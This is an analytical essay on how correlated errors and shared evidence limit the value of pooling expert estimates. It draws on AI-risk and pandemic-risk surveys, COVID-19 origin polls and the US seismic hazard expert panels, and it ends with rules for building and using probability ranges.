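Suppose there are ten arguments for danger and ten against, all equally strong, and each multiplies or divides the odds by 1.6. Someone who knew all twenty would stay at their starting probability, say 1%. If researchers have found eight of the arguments for danger and four of those against, a reader who starts at 1% and weighs all twelve perfectly will multiply the odds by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, and arrive at 6%. Every other reader who does the same will also arrive at 6%, so averaging any number of their estimates leaves the error unchanged, even though none of them has deferred to anyone.

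Aird's norm can't remove this error, because an independent impression ignores only the fact that other people hold their conclusions and may still draw on their reasons. Someone can therefore form an independent impression while relying entirely on other people to find the arguments.

The people who judge AI risk are also a selected group. As the Samotsvety member observed, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will probably go and do something else. Suppose a sound argument persuades 30% of the people who hear it and an unsound one persuades 10%. If only the persuaded stay, everyone in the field agrees in both cases. By Barnett's test their agreement is worthless as evidence, because it was certain in advance, even though each of them might have spotted a flaw in the argument. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what share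 of everyone who heard the argument was persuaded, but nobody recorded the people who left.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates of AI risk, and attributed this partly to social pressure. Taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more open to many beliefs, true or not. One reply was that the idea of AI destroying humanity sounds so strange that people need time, and others to talk to, before they can take it seriously. Both explanations predict the rise, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

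The same reply made a stronger objection, that the field is old enough for the imbalance to matter less. A tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. The example of twenty arguments supports this if each further hour of searching is less likely than the last to turn up something new. Early on, the neglected side might have found one of its ten arguments while the side with ten times the effort had found six, which inflates the odds by a factor of 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. Much later, the neglected side might have found nearly nine and the other side all ten, and the factor falls below 2.

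How far this helps depends on whether people have kept searching for arguments about the same kinds of AI systems. Sempere points out that many of the early arguments imagined systems quite unlike those that deep learning has produced, and he is unsure which of them still apply. Each change in how people build AI makes new arguments possible on both sides, so the side with more people searching gets ahead again. The reply accepted that people had put shallower effort into arguing against the case, more often to win a casual argument or write an editorial than as full-time research.

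Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10% and thought figures of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong, but warned that the post was a reaction to a circle of people from 2016 to 2019 whose views may have changed. Some readers habitually make a similar correction. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, replied that they found the arguments persuasive but lowered their estimate to near 5% because of worries like Sempere's. They noted that this discounting gives the most worried people a reason to exaggerate. It also creates a new source of shared error, because everyone who applies the same discount will be wrong together if it is too large or too small.

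A better correction would be to carry out the missing search for sceptical arguments. According to the Samotsvety member, sceptics questioned on the spot will give weak reasons that have good rebuttals, but their case might look much more competitive if they spent years working on it. Sempere would also like to know what people conclude from working with the most advanced AI systems, but many of these people have already heard the AI safety community's arguments, so it is hard to tell what they would have thought otherwise.

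## Estimates of pandemic risk

People who estimate pandemic risk can consult centuries of outbreaks, while nobody has yet seen AI cause a catastrophe. The outbreak record makes each pandemic estimate more accurate, but because experts share it, its gaps affect all their estimates. Pandemic experts are therefore not necessarily less dependent on one another than AI risk experts.

A good historical record can lower the effective number of independent experts while making their average estimate more accurate. Suppose an AI expert's errors have a variance of 1, half of it shared with colleagues, while a pandemic expert's errors have a variance of 0.2, of which 0.15 comes from flaws in the record they all use. The errors then have a correlation of 0.5 among AI experts and 0.75 among pandemic experts, so a large panel is equivalent to 2 independent experts on AI and 1.3 on pandemics. The pandemic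 panel is still much more accurate, because the error variance of its average is 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the AI panel.

All this assumes that the record covers the risk in question. It covers natural pandemics fairly well and engineered ones hardly at all.

### Where the record stops

The best evidence on natural extinction risk is that humans have survived for roughly 200,000 years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record to put an upper bound on the yearly risk from all natural causes together. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it would be 10%. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 implies a risk of about 0.09% between 2022 and 2100, so anyone who puts the risk from natural pandemics well above that needs to explain why.

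Both groups in the 2022 existential risk tournament stayed below it. The organisers asked about natural and engineered pathogens in surveys before and after the main event, because the funders feared that debating them in the open might spread dangerous information. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven the second. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives these medians, where a catastrophe again means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

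| Outcome by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |

The superforecasters put a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1%, slightly above their figure for an engineered one.

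The factor of 100 is far larger than the factor of 8 between the same tournament's groups on extinction from AI. At least one of the two medians must be off by a factor of ten or more. The small number of experts, seven or fourteen, does not come close to explaining the gap. If each expert were typically off by a factor of ten, independently of the others, their median would be off by only a factor of two or three.

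The biorisk experts and the superforecasters are fairly close on the probability of an engineered-pathogen catastrophe, and disagree mostly about whether it would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate gives a rough probability that it would, which is about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. The same calculation for AI gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so on AI the two groups disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen but roughly agree about how bad it would be. An engineered-pathogen catastrophe at least resembles past events, but there is no precedent for one that kills nearly everyone.

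The experts expected more uses of biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. A general tendency to give high estimates would have raised both forecasts. The experts' high estimate for extinction looks more like a specific belief about the most extreme outcomes, perhaps one they learned from the same few texts. The organisers recruited some participants through channels close to the EA community, and picked some of the experts because they already studied catastrophic risks.

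Specialists disagreed widely even in older surveys that did not ask about extinction. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) asked about 60 experts how likely a large-scale attack with biological weapons was within ten years. The average answer was a little under 60%, and individual answers ranged from almost no chance to near certainty. Because the answers varied so much, averaging them removes much of the individual error, though any error the experts share remains.

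The ten years are now over, and no such attack is publicly known. An expert who said 1% gave this outcome a 99% chance, while one who said 58% gave it a 42% chance, so it favours the first expert by a factor of only 2.4. It favours an estimate of 1% over one of 90% by a factor of about ten. A decade without a known attack can therefore be strong evidence against experts who were nearly certain of one, but it does little to show which of the others were better calibrated.

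### Wrong about AI in both directions

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest study so far of how experts think AI might change pandemic risk. It reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and the others knew only one.

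Experts and generalists estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies and the firms that sell synthetic genetic material adopted certain safeguards. The generalists gave similar answers.

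Most of the 68 participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Although the participants came from several professions, most underestimated the speed of AI progress, as AI experts and superforecasters have repeatedly done. A biologist who has never met an AI researcher can still share the researcher's error, because both base their expectations of AI progress on the same few years of experience.

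The mistake probably fed into the 0.3%. An unconditional forecast is an average over the cases where the condition holds and where it does not, so

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × (risk if AI falls short)

where p is the chance that AI reaches the level in time. The last term can't be negative, so p can be at most 20%. (Medians need not obey this exactly.) Once o3 had matched the virologists, the panel's own numbers pointed to something near 1.5%, five times the headline figure.

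A later panel's forecast did not rise to the first panel's conditional forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when the condition had already held for months. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although their question was broader and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But either the first panel had overstated how much the virology test matters, or the second had not accounted for the condition being met. Using a panel's conditional forecast in place of its headline number is otherwise a good way to remove an error about timing, but people may not believe their own conditional forecasts once the condition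 comes true.

The second survey also found an error in the opposite direction. The organisation Active Site had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work over eight weeks, some with only the internet and some with AI systems as well. The forecasters predicted what share would finish three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
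| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the least accurate estimates. Perhaps people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was at first. If so, the members of a panel of virologists would share that error, which a mixed panel would partly avoid. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy.

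The trial is weak evidence. Its percentages are consistent with 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the first answers had spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%, and the second answers were closer together. Parry and colleagues take this narrowing as a sign of growing consensus. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the narrowing is probably deference, as in a Delphi study.

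### What the COVID-19 experts had read

Experts rarely say what evidence they have seen, so it is hard to tell how much of it they share. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) did ask, in a survey conducted with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, and reported in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They invited 1,138 scientists to judge where the virus came from and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries, including 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists. They left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China, because scientists there might be at risk.

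On average, respondents gave a 77% chance to a natural origin, in which the virus passed from an animal to a person outside any research, and a 21% chance to a research accident. The median for a natural origin was 90%, and a quarter of respondents put its chance above 95%, while about one in five gave some other origin at least a 50% chance. Virologists gave a natural origin an average of 82% and epidemiologists 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

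Respondents also marked which of eight listed documents they knew. Only 22% knew of DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal by a group that included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Many supporters of the laboratory hypothesis treat the proposal as central evidence. 33% said they knew a paper that Ackerman and colleagues had invented to check whether respondents were paying attention. Medical Brief reports that the data scientist Gilles Demaneuf, who favours a laboratory origin, concluded that at least 78% of the experts were very badly informed. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, replied that a person can have real expertise without knowing every study.

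Because some respondents ticked the invented paper, the true share who had read any given document is unknown. Random ticking would have given DEFUSE about as many ticks as the fake, so some respondents probably mistook the fake's plausible title for something they half remembered. If 22% of respondents did know DEFUSE, two chosen at random would both know it 5% of the time, exactly one would know it 34% of the time, and neither would 61% of the time. The experts' evidence from this document would then overlap very little.

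Respondents who knew at least four of the documents gave a natural origin an average probability of 76%, and those who knew fewer gave it 78%. If unshared evidence were driving their opinions, the two groups should have differed more. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *Specialist Opinion* that 11% of respondents knew none of the documents and still gave an answer. He also asks how scientists can hold strong opinions when 51% of them say that major gaps remain in the research.

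Respondents may be relying on history. Most known pandemics came from animals, and nine in ten respondents expect the next one to do the same. Someone who starts at 90% for that reason and finds the specific evidence inconclusive will stay at 90%, whatever they have read. That would explain why respondents are confident and why their confidence does not vary with their reading. It would also mean that the 168 experts are mostly reporting one shared starting probability. If everyone started at 50% and five of them reached 90% on separate evidence, their pooled estimate would be 99.998%, but if everyone started at 90% and stayed there, it would be 90% with either five experts or 168.

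The recruitment method may also have made respondents slightly less independent. Thirty of the 168 joined on the recommendation of 17 others, and people tend to recommend colleagues whose judgment they respect.

A second panel reached nearly the same figures. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 superforecasters gave 74% to a natural origin and 25% to a research accident after ten weeks and more than 750 comments. The superforecasters have a different skill from the scientists, but their judgment was not fully independent. John Halstead, a co-author of the scientists' survey, also commissioned this one and gave the superforecasters a reading list with papers on both sides. They also started from the prevailing scientific view, so their 74% partly reflects what scientists had already said.

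The scientists' estimate for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67% in the days after they received the reading list, but was back at 74% by the end. Ten of the 54 still thought an accident was the most likely cause, and the group's answers had settled into two clusters. Most agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people, but they disagreed about whether Chinese officials had behaved as an authoritarian government would in any crisis, or as one hiding an accident would. The scientists' training gives them no special advantage on that question.

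More experts could not have settled the origin of COVID-19, because the necessary data are missing. In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a World Health Organization group reported that most evidence supported an animal origin but that it never got what it needed to assess a laboratory accident, according to *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025), a news summary from the American Society for Clinical Pathology.

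The unresolved origin of COVID-19 also affects other estimates, such as the base rate of epidemics that people cause and that kill more than 100,000. If the count starts in 1945 and leaves out older disputed outbreaks, a 25% chance that COVID-19 was an accident gives a quarter of an event in 80 years, or 0.3% a year. This equals both panels' median partly by luck, since the rate depends on where the count starts. Proof of an accident would raise the rate to 1.25%, and proof of a natural origin would leave no events to count. Forty-two percent of the scientists said that proof of an accident would make them think a research accident more likely to cause the next pandemic. People who reason this way will share any error they make about the origin of COVID-19.

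### Tracing the figures for extinction

The best-known estimates of extinction from engineered pandemics agree rather closely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from them over the next century at 1 in 30, and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. According to the blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, many leading effective altruists put the risk from biological causes by 2100 between 1.0% and 3.3%, with Ord's estimate the highest. These figures come from three or four people and differ only by a factor of three, but they may not be independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

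Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie gave three estimates in a 2017 paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. The first came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%. They based the second on estimates of how often research on dangerous pathogens might cause a pandemic, assuming that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would threaten humanity's existence. They extrapolated the third from the death tolls of past attacks with biological and chemical weapons.

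The third estimate is a calculation that anyone can repeat. If the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^−0.5, the chance that it kills more than 5 billion is about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a death toll that high would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year, or about 0.014% over a century. The survey's 2% is about 140 times higher.

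Small errors in the exponent greatly change the answer when the curve is extended this far. An exponent of −0.4 makes the answer nine times higher, and −0.6 makes it nine times lower. Past attacks killed few people, so they provide little evidence about the exponent at the death tolls that matter, and every estimate that extends the same curve shares any error in it. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits a similar kind of curve to the death tolls of historical epidemics and concludes that the tail falls too slowly for the yearly risk to be astronomically low. An earlier fit by the same author to the death tolls of wars gave an astronomically low figure. Both fits use the same method, so the difference comes only from the data.

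Ord's 1 in 30 has no such derivation. He offered it as his own judgment after weighing everything he knew. Ord, Millett, Snyder-Beattie, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2008 survey, all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The 2% and the 1 in 30 thus come from one circle of colleagues and should count as not much more than one source. The tournament's biorisk experts, whose estimate was 1%, were partly drawn from a wider circle engaged with the same ideas. Their median for natural extinction, 0.01%, is the same as Ord's 1 in 10,000.

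Newer work involves some of the same people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines past cases and expert judgment with a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. Its acknowledgements include Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote both the 2015 bioweapons survey and the 2024 survey on COVID-19, and Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament. This overlap is not improper in a small field, where the alternative is to ask people who know less. But if the next estimate agrees with the last one, that will be partly because some of the same people contributed to both.

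### Which field learns faster

The AI experts most worried about catastrophe rely mainly on the same arguments. Pandemic experts rely on the same data about natural outbreaks, and for engineered ones they also rely on the same arguments, some of which are secret. *Exaggerating the risks* criticizes how hard it is to get effective altruists to say directly what the threat is supposed to be. They are reluctant because a detailed answer might help someone carry it out. Critics can examine Yudkowsky's published case for AI doom, but they can't search an unpublished argument for gaps, and outsiders have to defer to the few who know it.

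Errors from shared data are usually more likely to be corrected, because new outbreaks add to the record whatever the experts think. The correction is slow, however, since severe natural pandemics come decades apart, and seven years after COVID-19 appeared, researchers still can't say for certain whether it had a natural origin. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within months. Forecasters have therefore learned a good deal about the pace of AI, but very little about whether AI will seek power, the question that divides the sceptics from the concerned.

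Experiments such as Active Site's can quickly change estimates of the risk of engineered pandemics. Within a few months, after nine novices succeeded in that experiment, the forecasters' median estimate fell by a third. The forecasters also predicted that their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found a fivefold gain from AI, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. In the 2023 collaboration on AI, by contrast, eight weeks of argument hardly changed the sceptics' views. Few disputes about AI catastrophe have a test that both sides accept and that could be run next year.

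However, AI is now an input to estimates of biological risk, so anyone who is wrong about the pace of AI will be wrong about both risks. A biorisk panel can't serve as an outside check on AI experts if it shares their error. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which several leading AI models forecast biological and other risks every week, can't serve as one either. The models choose their own searches, but they read much the same material as the human experts, including those experts' forecasts.

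Active Site's trial used the AI systems of mid-2025. The forecasters expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial is repeated in 2026, and 11% if it is repeated in 2030. These increases are small, but experts in the forecasters' field once expected AI to take five years to do something it did in months.

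## Setting a range from a few independent judgments: the seismic hazard panels

Regulators often have to act before experts settle their disagreements. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed to know how likely severe shaking was at each nuclear power plant east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are so rare there that seismologists know little about what causes them. A major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. After reconsidering the chance of another there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, the US Geological Survey urged the commission in 1982 to assess the threat.

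The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to question experts. Eleven seismicity experts each drew a map of earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in them. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how shaking weakens with distance. Livermore combined every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, making 55 pairs. A group of electricity companies funded a second study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI used six teams of geoscientists instead of individual seismicity experts, and its own analysts weighted three ground-motion models.

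Each study estimated the hazard at a site, meaning the yearly chance that shaking exceeds a given strength. According to a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, the studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher. The average estimates differed by orders of magnitude, although both groups used the same or similar data. The medians were much closer.

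### One expert and a long tail

When estimates span several powers of ten, their average mostly reflects the largest. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of strong shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times as high.

Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, known in the published results only as Expert 5, had an effect of this kind. His model combined a Californian relationship between an earthquake's felt intensity and ground acceleration with an eastern North American one for how intensity falls with distance. The consulting firm Risk Engineering recommended leaving him out because shaking in the East has a different frequency and duration, so the Californian relationship might not hold there, and because combining the two in this way biases the result.

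The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) advised the department's sites on how to use both studies. One draft left out Expert 5 and the next put him back. A commenter told the department that including him would raise the recommended acceleration by 25% to 40%. The final advice was to use the median curves from both studies, without Expert 5.

Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) shows the effect of including Expert 5 at one site, a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The median estimate of the shaking on rock with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a year was 0.25g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) with the other four Livermore ground-motion experts and 0.31g with all five. EPRI's figure was 0.21g. Pooling the Livermore and EPRI studies gave 0.22g with or without Expert 5.

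He was not the whole explanation. The Department of Energy noted that Livermore's average hazard generally lay above the 85th percentile of the laboratory's own results, so more than 85% of the combinations of opinion implied a lower hazard than the average did. Much of this upper tail came from the seismicity experts. Livermore had sent them questionnaires asking for two numbers, a and b, in the standard formula for the yearly number of earthquakes, N, of magnitude m:

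log₁₀ N = a − bm

It also asked how uncertain they were about each number. Suppose an expert says that a is 3, give or take 0.5, and b is 1, give or take 0.1. The best guesses imply one earthquake of magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. A high a of 3.5 with a low b of 0.9 implies one every 630 years, 16 times as often. But that combination also implies eight times as many earthquakes of magnitude 4, which records of small earthquakes could easily rule out. Ranges that look modest for each number separately can therefore imply absurd rates for the largest earthquakes.

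In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes, and asked directly how often earthquakes of two particular sizes occur. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the experts' preferred rates barely changed but their uncertainty shrank greatly. At an acceleration of 0.2g, the new seismicity answers alone cut the average hazard by a factor of 5. New ground-motion answers cut it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site, and Expert 5 had by then changed his model. The experts had disagreed far less than the original averages suggested, and together the changes cut the average hazard by a factor of 5 to 30, which removed most of the gap between the two studies.

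Averages of this kind are still sensitive to outliers. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which present a 2023 model of US earthquake hazard, include a warning that a few outlying combinations of assumptions can dominate the average.

### Representing a community instead of counting votes

In 1993 the commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that hazard studies differ mainly because of their procedures, not because of disputes in earth science. It proposed that a study should represent the views of the informed technical community, meaning what all qualified experts would think if they had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. A panel is a sample of that community, so its members'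 votes matter only as evidence of what the community would think.

For the hardest questions, a small team runs a series of workshops. Experts may present a favourite model, but their main job is to evaluate all the models, including those of rivals. The team treats an argument as understood only when the listeners can explain it back to whoever made it. Each expert then gives a personal estimate with a range of uncertainty, and separately estimates what the whole community would say. Palley and Soll asked people a similar second question to correct a crowd's estimate, but here the team uses it to describe the community's views. An expert can defend an estimate while admitting that most colleagues would give a higher one.

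This makes agreement easier to reach, because the experts have to agree only on how to describe their disagreement. In the committee's trial workshops, experts who would each have picked a different ground-motion model gave remarkably similar weights when they could weight several models.

Budnitz and colleagues say equal weights are fair only if the experts are equally credible and either independent, which they consider virtually impossible, or equally interdependent. They aim for equal interdependence by showing every expert all the data and models. This deliberately gives up some independence, as Clemen and Winkler's formula would measure it, so that the experts have a chance to find errors that come from misreading one another's work or ignoring a data set. Discussion can bring the experts' answers closer together, so the uncertainty has to come from the ranges they state, which should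 widen as they see how much others disagree.

The committee needed a way to handle outliers. In an earlier study, one expert had given a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the scale of felt effects and damage, throughout the Northwestern US. On a panel of five, equal weights give that view a fifth of the total. If only one expert in a hundred holds it, the committee's approach gives it a weight of 1 in 100. In the earlier example, where one expert says 1 in 1,000 and the others say 1 in 100,000, this reduces the average hazard from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000, which is still twice the others' estimate.

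The committee described four levels of study. In the three simplest, a single analyst surveys the literature and consults experts without convening a formal panel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since issued two sets of more detailed guidance, and calls the approach the SSHAC process, after the committee's initials.

### What the procedure leaves open

The National Research Council reviewed the 1997 report and thought its most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation can improve a study. This dependence on the choice of experts is also a weakness, because two equally conscientious teams could choose different ones. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the reviewers also noted that much, if not most, of the effort in such a study would go into handling uncertainty. Elsewhere in the review, they warned that no amount of statistical work can fully make up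 for missing data.

The informed community is also hypothetical and can't be polled, because only the panel has been through the workshops. The team has to judge whether an outlier is alone or represents a tenth of the field, and whether the outlier's reasons are sound. Budnitz and colleagues warn that strong personalities and negotiation can produce a false consensus. The other panel members, who help to judge the outlier, may also share the error that the outlier is trying to correct. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2022 that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would have looked like an outlier to both groups in that year's existential risk tournament.

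Representing a community also doesn't protect against an error that most of the community shares. If 95 of 100 informed experts have learned the same mistaken theory, a faithful representation gives it 95% of the weight. A regulator may reasonably accept this, since a decision that reflects the state of a field is easier to defend than one that relies on a single adviser. But the community's distribution shows what experts believe, and it can be much narrower than the uncertainty about the truth.

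### Three rules for a range

People who work on AI or pandemic risk have no integrating team, and many readers simply want to know which probabilities to take seriously. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%, provide a test of three possible rules:

- take the lowest and highest answers;
- take a percentile range, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile of all answers;
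- find the schools of opinion whose errors are largely independent, and take one representative estimate from each.

Suppose each school has 11 members, whose odds typically differ from their school's median by a factor of four. Then 100 like-minded people join one school. They have read the same texts as the existing members and bring no new evidence. The table shows typical ranges if the answers in each school follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale.

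| Respondents | Lowest to highest | 10th to 90th percentile | One estimate per school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 0.013% to 69% | 0.04% to 44% | 0.12% to 20% |
| 111 sceptics, 11 concerned | 0.004% to 69% | 0.02% to 2.3% | 0.12% to 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 111 concerned | 0.013% to 89% | 1.2% to 58% | 0.12% to 20% |

The percentile range changes most. When 100 sceptics join, the top of the range falls from 44% to 2.3%, because the concerned group is now only 9% of the respondents and most of its answers lie above the 90th percentile. When 100 concerned people join, the bottom of the range rises by a factor of about 30. The range from the lowest to the highest answer also widens, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extreme view. (If every newcomer gave exactly their school's median, the extremes would not change, but the percentiles still would.)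 Only the range with one estimate per school is the same in both cases, so it is the best of the three at limiting the effect of adding many people from one school.

EPRI's study had some of this protection, because a team that added three geoscientists would still have provided only one of the six sets of interpretations. In Livermore's study, each added individual would have provided another set.

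### Who decides what a school is

The rule of one estimate per school depends on someone defining the schools. Splitting a school never narrows the range, and it widens the range if a new part's median falls outside it. Merging two schools can narrow the range. Whoever defines the schools could therefore widen the range by dividing the sceptics until one group puts the risk at one in a billion, or narrow it by putting everyone in a single school with a median of 2%.

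A worse problem is that defining schools by their answers can make one school look like two. Suppose 100 people belong to one school, with a median estimate of 5% and odds that typically differ from the median by a factor of about three. Splitting them at the median and treating each half as a school gives representative estimates of 2.3% and 10%. This objection applies to the 2023 collaboration, because part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% comes from selecting people with opposed views.

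A better approach is to define schools by what their members have read, who trained them and whom they defer to, before looking at their estimates. Where people have forecast questions that now have answers, one can also check whether different schools made different errors. The division into schools can vary with the question. The tournament's experts and superforecasters seem to be separate schools on whether advanced AI would kill people, but they belong to one school on the pace of AI, because both underestimated how fast it would progress. A range between their forecasts of that pace would have missed the actual pace.

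The chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest estimates also depends on the number of schools. If the schools' errors are independent, and each is as likely to be too high as too low, that chance is 50% with two schools, 75% with three and 94% with five. If two schools' errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, it falls from 50% to 44%. Two schools selected for their opposed views probably do better than this, but their estimates still don't mark the ends of a 90% range.

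### Should one eccentric set a bound?

In the 2023 collaboration, one sceptic's first estimate of the risk was 0.0000001%. If the lowest answer sets the lower bound, that person's choice of how many zeros to write moves the bound by several powers of ten. Similarly, one respondent who says 99% can set the upper bound. The committee dealt with outliers by giving them a small weight, but that doesn't work for a range, which either includes an estimate or excludes it.

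A lone dissenter who has examined different evidence may be as informative as a large school of experts who think alike, which is a reason to let one person set a bound. But some people are wrong, and a range that includes every answer anyone has given would run from almost 0% to almost 100% on most questions.

A reasonable compromise is to let a lone view set a bound if it rests on a separate line of evidence and its holder can answer the main objections in terms opponents recognise. A forecaster who gives 99% because a friend did would fail the first condition. Expert 5 would have had difficulty meeting the second, because his use of a Californian relationship in the East was open to a specific technical objection. Someone still has to judge whether a view meets these conditions, and that person should come from outside the school the dissenter is criticising.

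### How narrow a range can be

Even a panel that covers every school of thought can produce a range that is too narrow. Suppose experts' errors in log-odds (natural logs) have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a typical expert's odds are off by a factor of 4.5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.4. Averaging cannot reduce the shared part of the variance, which is 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.9, for a standard deviation of 0.95.

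If the panel's median is 5%, its log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.95 = 1.86 on either side, from −4.80 to −1.08, which is 0.8% to 25% in probability. The panel cannot justify a narrower 95% range, however many people answer. The table gives the range for other correlations.

| Error correlation | Ten experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% to 16% | 2.0% to 12% |
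| 0.2 | 1.1% to 20% | 1.4% to 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.7% to 28% | 0.8% to 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% to 36% | 0.5% to 34% |

With a correlation of 0.4, increasing the panel from ten people to a million hardly changes the range. A mistake in the assumed correlation affects the range more than the panel size does, and a shared bias would widen every range in the table.

A range taken from the panel's own answers can become too narrow when experts move towards one another. With the same assumptions, the middle 80% of a large panel's answers runs from 1.2% to 19% and contains the truth 88% of the time. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's median after a Delphi round, this range narrows to between 2.4% and 10%, and the chance that it contains the truth falls to 57%. The seismic committee's workshops could have the same effect if experts merely copied one another, which is why its procedure puts so much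 emphasis on reasons.

### What a range is for

A range is useful to someone whose decision rule can use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. At a probability of 5%, the safeguard is worth $5 billion. Over the range from 0.8% to 25%, it is worth between $0.8 billion and $25 billion.

One cautious rule is to act only if every probability in the range supports the action. Under this rule, a decision maker would approve the safeguard at $0.5 billion and reject it at $30 billion. The rule doesn't settle the choice at $3 billion, because the answer depends on which probability is right. The decision maker then has to consider something else, such as whether the spending can stop later.

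The maximin rule instead compares the worst expected outcomes. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is highest at 25%, where it is $250 billion. With the safeguard at $3 billion, it is $225 billion plus $3 billion, or $228 billion, so the rule favors buying the safeguard. In this example, it favors buying at any price up to a tenth of the expected loss at the upper bound. That limit is $20 billion if the upper bound is 20%, and $99 billion if one respondent's 99% sets the bound.

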